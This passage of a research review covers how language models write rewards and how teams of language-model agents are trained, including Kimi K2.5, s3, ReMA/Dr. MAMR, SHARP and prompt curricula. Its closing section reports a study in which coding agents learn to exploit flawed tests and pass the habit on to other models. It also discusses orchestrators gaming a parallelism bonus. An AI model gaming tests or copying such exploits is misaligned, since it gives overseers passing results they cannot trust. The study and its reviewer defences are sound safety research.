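*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* presents Visual Inspection of Policies (VIP), which uses a small open model, VideoLLaMA2-7B, to name the next training task. The model receives recordings of StarCraft battles, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It sometimes names a battle that doesn't exist, so a second program finds the closest valid name.

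In one example, the agents won 0% of their battles, but the video showed them gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to a single remaining enemy. VIP kept them on the same task, even though a 0% win rate suggests that a task is too hard, and their win rate rose to about 80%.

The paper reports that VIP produced better curricula than both a version without video and methods that score tasks numerically. Choosing tasks took only about 1% of the training time. But the version without video had little information for choosing tasks, since the text doesn't describe the battle. A count of surviving units would also have shown how close the agents were to winning, and a designer could add the count to the text without using a video model.

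### Keeping a guarantee

A reward program written by a language model can change the game's equilibria, because it can contain any kind of bonus. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by letting a model supply only the potential function. They tested the idea in Google Research Football.

The potential comes from CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors that are similar when the image and sentence match. The program draws the current state of the match as an image and compares it with an instruction, for example that the home players show cooperative attacking tactics. The potential is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the program sets it to zero at the end of the match. The players earn the discounted change in this potential, multiplied by a weight,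 so the extra rewards cancel over the whole match. If CLIP scores a formation wrongly, the error may slow learning but can't make a losing strategy optimal.

A second, larger model takes a replay and the training records as input and picks the next instruction from a prepared list. This needn't break the guarantee if the potential changes only between matches or the program handles the change correctly.

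Ma and colleagues report both a higher win rate and play that is closer to human common sense. The guarantee fits the first aim better than the second. If an odd-looking formation wins the most matches, it remains optimal after shaping, because the potential can't make good-looking play worth more in total. The potential can only lead the players towards a different solution while they are still learning. A designer who wants a certain style of play, even if it means fewer wins, has to change the task reward.

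### Is reward engineering ending?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that writing rewards by hand for teams of agents is becoming obsolete. They expect people to describe what they want in ordinary language, and a language model to turn the description into a reward and adjust it as the agents change. They think this will preserve more of the designer's intention than a list of weights does, and make the goal easier for others to check.

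Su and colleagues draw their main evidence from single agents. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. The researchers acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents "remain limited", and they propose five experiments without running them.

The later GARDEN results support part of the argument, since one program worked in several scenarios. But the model read code and ran experiments before writing that program, which is much more than translating a sentence. It could also read the default bonuses, so it started from a reward that people had already designed. Overcooked and StarCraft are popular public benchmarks, and a model may have seen rewards for them in its training data. Su and colleagues suggest testing on new variants for this reason.

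Querying the model costs little. Su and colleagues put a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, and Wu's calls cost 47 cents per training run. Testing the programs takes more resources because it requires training agents. Urgun and Gungor trained eight pairs of cooks per kitchen to find a reward. GARDEN's search takes up to 33 training runs, or about 165 million steps, before training starts in a new scenario. The search is worthwhile only if the designer reuses the reward or can't find a good one with less computation. No study here tested a simple search over the weights of hand-written bonuses with the same number of runs.

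Models also write rewards that fail, as the first draft for the marines did. Selecting by task reward catches such failures if the task reward measures what the designer wants. This selection missed a failure in the pot task, where Eureka's best policy lifted the pot with the arms in unnatural positions that would be hard to reproduce on real robots. The simulator counted this as a success because it checked only the pot's height and tilt.

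People still did much of the design work in all these systems. They defined the task reward and, depending on the system, wrote templates, example rewards, helper functions or lists of instructions. Su and colleagues expect engineers to keep refining the models' drafts in the near future. Their first proposed experiment would compare model-written rewards with expert ones over ten training runs each and record the hours of human work. GARDEN's battle experiments come closest to that test so far, but their baseline was a general default reward, not one an expert had tuned for those battles.

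## Do these methods carry over to teams of language-model agents?

Lazy agents, sparse rewards and reward hacking all occur in teams of language models, and versions of the same remedies help. But most of the evidence comes from small models or from a developer's own tests.

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a piece of code or a message to a teammate. It rarely starts from nothing, because it already has skills from earlier training. A designer can also run as many copies of a model as the budget allows, so the number of agents becomes something to choose or learn. A team is worth training only if it does better than the same number of copies working independently. If one copy solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent copies solves it is 76%.

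The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2026) describes a model that learns to create and direct other agents. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) instead train identical agents that organise themselves by sending messages.

| | *Kimi K2.5* | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the work | One orchestrator | The agents themselves |
| Who learns | Only the orchestrator | All agents, which share one set of weights |
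| Extra reward for teamwork | Yes, annealed to zero | None |
| Limit on waste | A limit on running time | A cost for each token |

### An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can do a task alone or split it into subtasks, create sub-agents and run them in parallel. The sub-agents are earlier copies of the model. Moonshot AI freezes their weights because training all the agents at once tends to be unstable, and because a correct final answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent did its part well, which would make it hard to know which ones to reinforce. The sub-agents therefore don't learn alongside the orchestrator, but Moonshot AI still describes the feedback from them as delayed, sparse and non-stationary. The orchestrator trains with small sub-agents first and larger ones later, which saves computation but also changes the agents it has to direct.

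The orchestrator's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where r_perf measures the quality of the final answer, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the proportion of subtasks that they complete.

The second term, r_parallel, is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops using sub-agents. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the orchestrator is right 60% of the time when it works alone but only 50% when it splits the work, because it isn't yet good at writing subtasks. Training on r_perf alone pushes it to work alone, so it never gets the practice that might make it better at splitting. A bonus of 0.2 for creating sub-agents raises the expected reward for splitting to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone.

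But the orchestrator could create sub-agents with pointless subtasks, ignore the results and answer alone. That would earn 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, more than either honest strategy. Moonshot AI calls this spurious parallelism and added r_finish to prevent it. The term discourages subtasks that sub-agents can't complete, but a pointless subtask may be very easy to complete. Annealing gives stronger protection because λ₁ and λ₂ both fall to zero during training, after which pointless subtasks earn nothing. On the Kimi website, Moonshot AI describes this as staged reward shaping, which encourages parallel work early in training and then shifts towards task success.

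Moonshot AI also chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts don't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. The limit itself counts critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i. Among the sub-agents, only the one that takes the most steps in each stage counts. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 52 sub-agent steps as evenly as possible would reduce the total to 19. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a pointless five-step task would change neither total, so the limit encourages speed but doesn't penalize wasted computation.

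According to Moonshot AI's own figures, the swarm answered wide searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The F1 score, which combines how many of the required items were found with how many of the answers were right, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The website also gives an 80% reduction in running time, from separate internal tests. In the wide-search test, the orchestrator and every sub-agent could each take up to 100 steps, so extra computation may explain part of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, as the reward was meant to achieve, but this doesn't show how much each term of the reward contributed.

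### Identical agents with one team reward

Jha and colleagues give no reward for messages or for dividing the work. Each of their agents works on its own copy of the problem and can send a message to one teammate or to all of them at any time. No agent has a role or a fixed turn. Every agent receives the team reward

R = S · (1 − λ · min(1, Σ_i |τ_i| / NL))

S is 1 if at least one agent gets the right answer and 0 otherwise, |τ_i| is the number of tokens that agent i writes, N is the number of agents, L is each agent's token allowance, and λ is 0.25. A successful team receives a reward of 0.875 if it uses half its allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it. A failed team receives 0 however much it writes, because penalizing tokens after a failure would reward teams for giving up early. A message therefore raises the expected reward only if it makes success more likely or saves more tokens than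 it uses.

The agents learn with a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models that needs no critic. Eight teams attempt the same problem separately. Each team's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If two teams earn 1 and six earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of everything a team's members wrote, according to the team's advantage.

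An idle member of a winning team gets as much credit as the agent that found the answer. But training still discourages idleness if teams with an idle member win less often, as they did in one of the two tasks. Rewards can still be too sparse, because the agents learn nothing from a problem on which all eight teams fail. In that task, about 3% of teams succeeded early in training, so all eight would fail on about 78% of problems. Each update used 32 problems, so the agents would learn from only about seven of them.

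Jha and colleagues trained teams of four on two constructed tasks:

- **Numbers.** Each agent receives one private number, and the team has to return all the numbers in order. No agent can succeed without its teammates' numbers. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters and started without demonstrations.
- **Maze.** Each agent searches its own copy of a maze with 391 rooms and one exit. Any agent can find the exit alone, but teammates can save time by reporting which branches they have searched. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, first learned from scripted demonstrations in a smaller maze.

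In the maze, the main baseline is a model trained alone on the same problems, with the same number of agent attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent. At test time, four independent copies ran at once, and the group succeeded if any copy found the exit. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Maze, before | Maze, after |
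|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.6 | 93.2 | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Individual rewards | 1.6 | 12.5 | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6 | 34.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Team reward, no messages | not tested | not tested | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Independent copies | not tested | not tested | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| Team reward, no demonstrations | not tested | not tested | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Independent copies, no demonstrations | not tested | not tested | 12.0 | 15.1 |

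The team reward made a very large difference in the number task. Individual rewards depended only on whether an agent's own list was right, so sending its number helped only its teammates. Late in training, agents that never sent their number were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did, but teams with agents that never sent succeeded less often. This is a social dilemma like the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents increasingly waited for others to share first. Under the team reward, most teams settled on one broadcast from each agent. Their remaining failures were mostly copying errors by agents that had received every number.

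In the maze, individual rewards worked as well as the team reward, because reports from teammates help an agent find the exit and the agent loses little by sharing its own. Most of the team's ability came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning added only 4.7 points. Without demonstrations, the team did no better than independent copies.

The trained team outperformed independent copies by 9.4 points with four agents, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the difference was 7.3 points and remained significant. Removing messages lowered success by 19 points, but this probably overstates their value. The agents without messages had started from demonstrations in which teammates communicated, and they ended up 10 points worse than independent copies.

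Jha and colleagues also tested the trained models in groups of up to sixteen. In the number task with eight agents, training with the team reward beat imitation by 53 percentage points. The paper reports this as over 25 times as many solved problems, which implies success rates of about 55% and 2%. The lead fell to 18 points with twelve agents, and every method performed poorly with sixteen. Larger groups need more reliable communication. If each message is received and recorded correctly 95% of the time, an agent collects all its teammates' numbers 86% of the time in a group of four, but only 46% of the time in a group of sixteen.

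In the maze, the trained team's advantage over independent copies shrank as the group grew and disappeared at sixteen agents. The team reward also produced good teammates that were somewhat less skilled individually. When tested alone, an agent from the trained team did 8 points worse than an agent trained alone.

These results come from one training run per condition, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between runs. The prompt also included an example message that broadcast a number, which made the useful behaviour in the number task easier to find. It is still unknown whether a team reward alone would be enough for larger models on realistic work.

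### Lazy agents in a two-agent conversation

Giving every agent the same reward can fail when the agents have different jobs. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns to solve a maths problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both use the same model with different prompts, and the credit for every turn is based on the final answer.

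After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or repeated the plan, and the planner did most of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by hiding its turn from the model and checking how much the predictions for the next turn changed. The second agent's influence fell towards zero during training. The system's score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell slightly, from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised the score only to 75.6%.

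Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training loss. ReMA divides each conversation's update by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one. If the updates are otherwise the same size, a choice that leads to the short conversation gets three times the reinforcement. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so this weighting favoured them.

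This explanation holds for correct answers but not for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a short failed conversation a larger weight than a long one, and therefore a larger penalty, although they say the penalty is smaller. The loss favours laziness only to the extent that the reinforcement of short successes outweighs the penalties for short failures.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

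1. **Equal weight per turn.** The loss no longer divides by T.
2. **Reward for influence.** The program compares the probability of the next turn with and without the current one. It averages the result over turns with similar meaning from other attempts, so that the score depends less on wording.
3. **Restarts.** The second agent can discard its earlier work and start again. It earns a reward if discarding that work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty if it did the opposite.

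The reward for influence has the same weakness as the influence rewards for game-playing agents, since a misleading turn can also have a large effect on the next one. The published formula gives a negative score to a turn that made the next one more likely, so anyone implementing it would have to reverse the order of subtraction to reward such turns.

The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

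| | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, prompted only | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Averaged across benchmarks, ReMA's two agents scored lower than a single agent, while Dr. MAMR's scored higher. But the average counts every benchmark equally, regardless of how many problems it contains. With the 14B model, Dr. MAMR led the single agent by 4.4 points, and 1.4 of those came from solving three more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The single agent scored slightly higher on the two easiest benchmarks.

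On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, the 7B version of Dr. MAMR scored 52.3%, compared with 48.6% for a single agent. Without restarts, its two agents still beat the single agent, with 50.6%. They did worse than the single agent without the change to the loss (47.9%) or without the influence reward (45.3%).

### Credit for each worker

Influence on the next turn is only an indirect measure of whether an agent helped. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) measures the effect on the final answer instead. Its method, SHARP, trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers with search tools. The planner and workers use the same model, again trained with a form of GRPO.

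Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three terms: whether the final answer is right, how much the agent contributed to it, and whether its tool calls were valid. A worker's contribution is

credit = R(τ) − R(τ without the worker)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program masks the worker's part of the record and scores the result again. A worker gets 1 if the answer is right only with its help, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 if the worker makes no difference. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. If one of four workers was essential, the planner gets a quarter of the maximum, so it has a reason to avoid useless subtasks.

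This credit is a difference reward, although the paper calls it Shapley-based. If two workers find the same essential fact, masking either one leaves the answer correct, so both get 0, whereas their Shapley values would be 1/2 each. Masking a worker also leaves the other agents' actions unchanged, even those based on what that worker found. A worker may then get no credit because another agent had already repeated its discovery.

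With an eight-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks. That is 17% higher than a single agent trained with GRPO (27.9) and 6% higher than MATPO (30.8), the best multi-agent baseline. The larger figures in the abstract, 23.66% and 14.05%, are therefore not gains over the strongest baselines.

The contribution term helped most when both roles had it. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, the score was 47.0 without the term, 47.6 when only the planner had it, 48.0 when only the workers had it and 50.8 when both did. The share of worker calls that helped rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share that did harm fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. The other 83% made no difference by this measure. Some of those calls were probably redundant but still found something useful, though the planner still seems to have created many subtasks it didn't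 need.

### A curriculum in the prompt

A language model can use a curriculum without any training, because it can read lessons from earlier tasks. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this with four models from different developers, keeping their weights fixed. After each game, a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote strategic lessons based on the game's record, and the program added them to the players' prompts for the next game.

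The target task was a ten-round public goods game with four players. In each round, players choose how many tokens to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, although the group as a whole gains. Players can then pay to reduce another player's payoff. Before this game, the full curriculum used a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public goods game, each lasting three rounds.

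| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No earlier games | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game first | 199.0 |
| Full curriculum, shuffled order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum, neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4%. The lessons seem responsible, because the same games with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, gave the highest payoff of all. Players had good reason to defect in the short prisoner's dilemmas, and the written lessons carried this pessimism about cooperation into a longer game where cooperation could raise payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou found such pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they coded from the full curriculum, and in less than 5% with neutral advice.

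The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the models trained on these games, or if the curriculum began with games that reward cooperation. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because players without a curriculum averaged only 184.4 in a separate set of runs of what appears to be the same game. The higher payoff with neutral lessons doesn't show greater cooperation, since the paper lists a cooperation rate of 0% for both versions of the full curriculum.

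In a four-player stag hunt, a much simpler change, letting each player send one word before choosing, raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7%. In the public goods game, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier to 4, messages led everyone to contribute everything. With four players, though, that multiplier returns each contributed token to its contributor in full, so players no longer lose anything by contributing.

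### Reward hacking that spreads between agents

Bad habits can also pass between agents through the text they share. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using programming tasks with automatic tests. They deliberately used a test system with known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem.

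The experiment had three steps:

1. Train two open models on documents about the test system, then with reinforcement learning that rewards passing the tests. Both learned to exploit the flaws.
2. Give other models, the targets, three, five or ten programs that one of these source agents had written for other tasks and that had passed the tests.
3. Ask each target to solve a new task, and count how many of its programs are confirmed hacks.

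A program counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. This excludes programs that contain an exploit but also solve the problem, but it misses any new kind of exploit. The table shows the percentage of confirmed hacks for seven of the fourteen targets.

| Target | 3 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10 programs from Gemma-3-12B |
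|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Small open models could lead much stronger ones to cheat, but the effect depended heavily on the target model and on how the exploit looked. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen agent's hacks spread more because they resembled ordinary supporting code. A low cheating rate can mean that a model refuses to cheat or that it can't copy the exploit.

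A low hacking rate on the first attempt did not guarantee a low rate on retries. After seeing ten of the Qwen agent's programs, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 25% of the cases where it failed a task, saw the test results and tried again. Every target tested also produced some hacks when the Qwen agent wrote plans instead of code, compared with almost none when the planner had not learned to cheat.

Hu and colleagues then built chains in which each agent saw programs from the one before it. They show that a small proportion of hacks grows from one agent to the next if

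k · θ₁ / u₀ > 1

Here k is the number of example programs, θ₁ is the chance that an agent produces a hack after seeing one hacked example, and u₀ is its chance of passing the tests when it has seen none. With five examples and a θ₁ of 6%, the value is 0.6 if the agent passes half its tasks honestly, so hacking dies out. If it passes only 20%, the value is 1.5 and hacking spreads. Harder tasks produce fewer honest solutions, so hacks make up a larger share of the examples. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, hacks became more common after the original source had left, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

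The targets' weights didn't change in any of these tests, so freezing an agent's weights doesn't stop it from picking up a habit from what it reads. The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues chose a flawed test system and supplied the hacked examples as a teammate's work.

Asking agents to review their own code reduced the number of hacks for every model tested, but most models still produced some. A separate reviewer blocked most hacks, and several reviewers let almost none through when the coder could revise rejected work. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they knew a program had passed the tests, so it is safer to withhold that result until they have judged the code.
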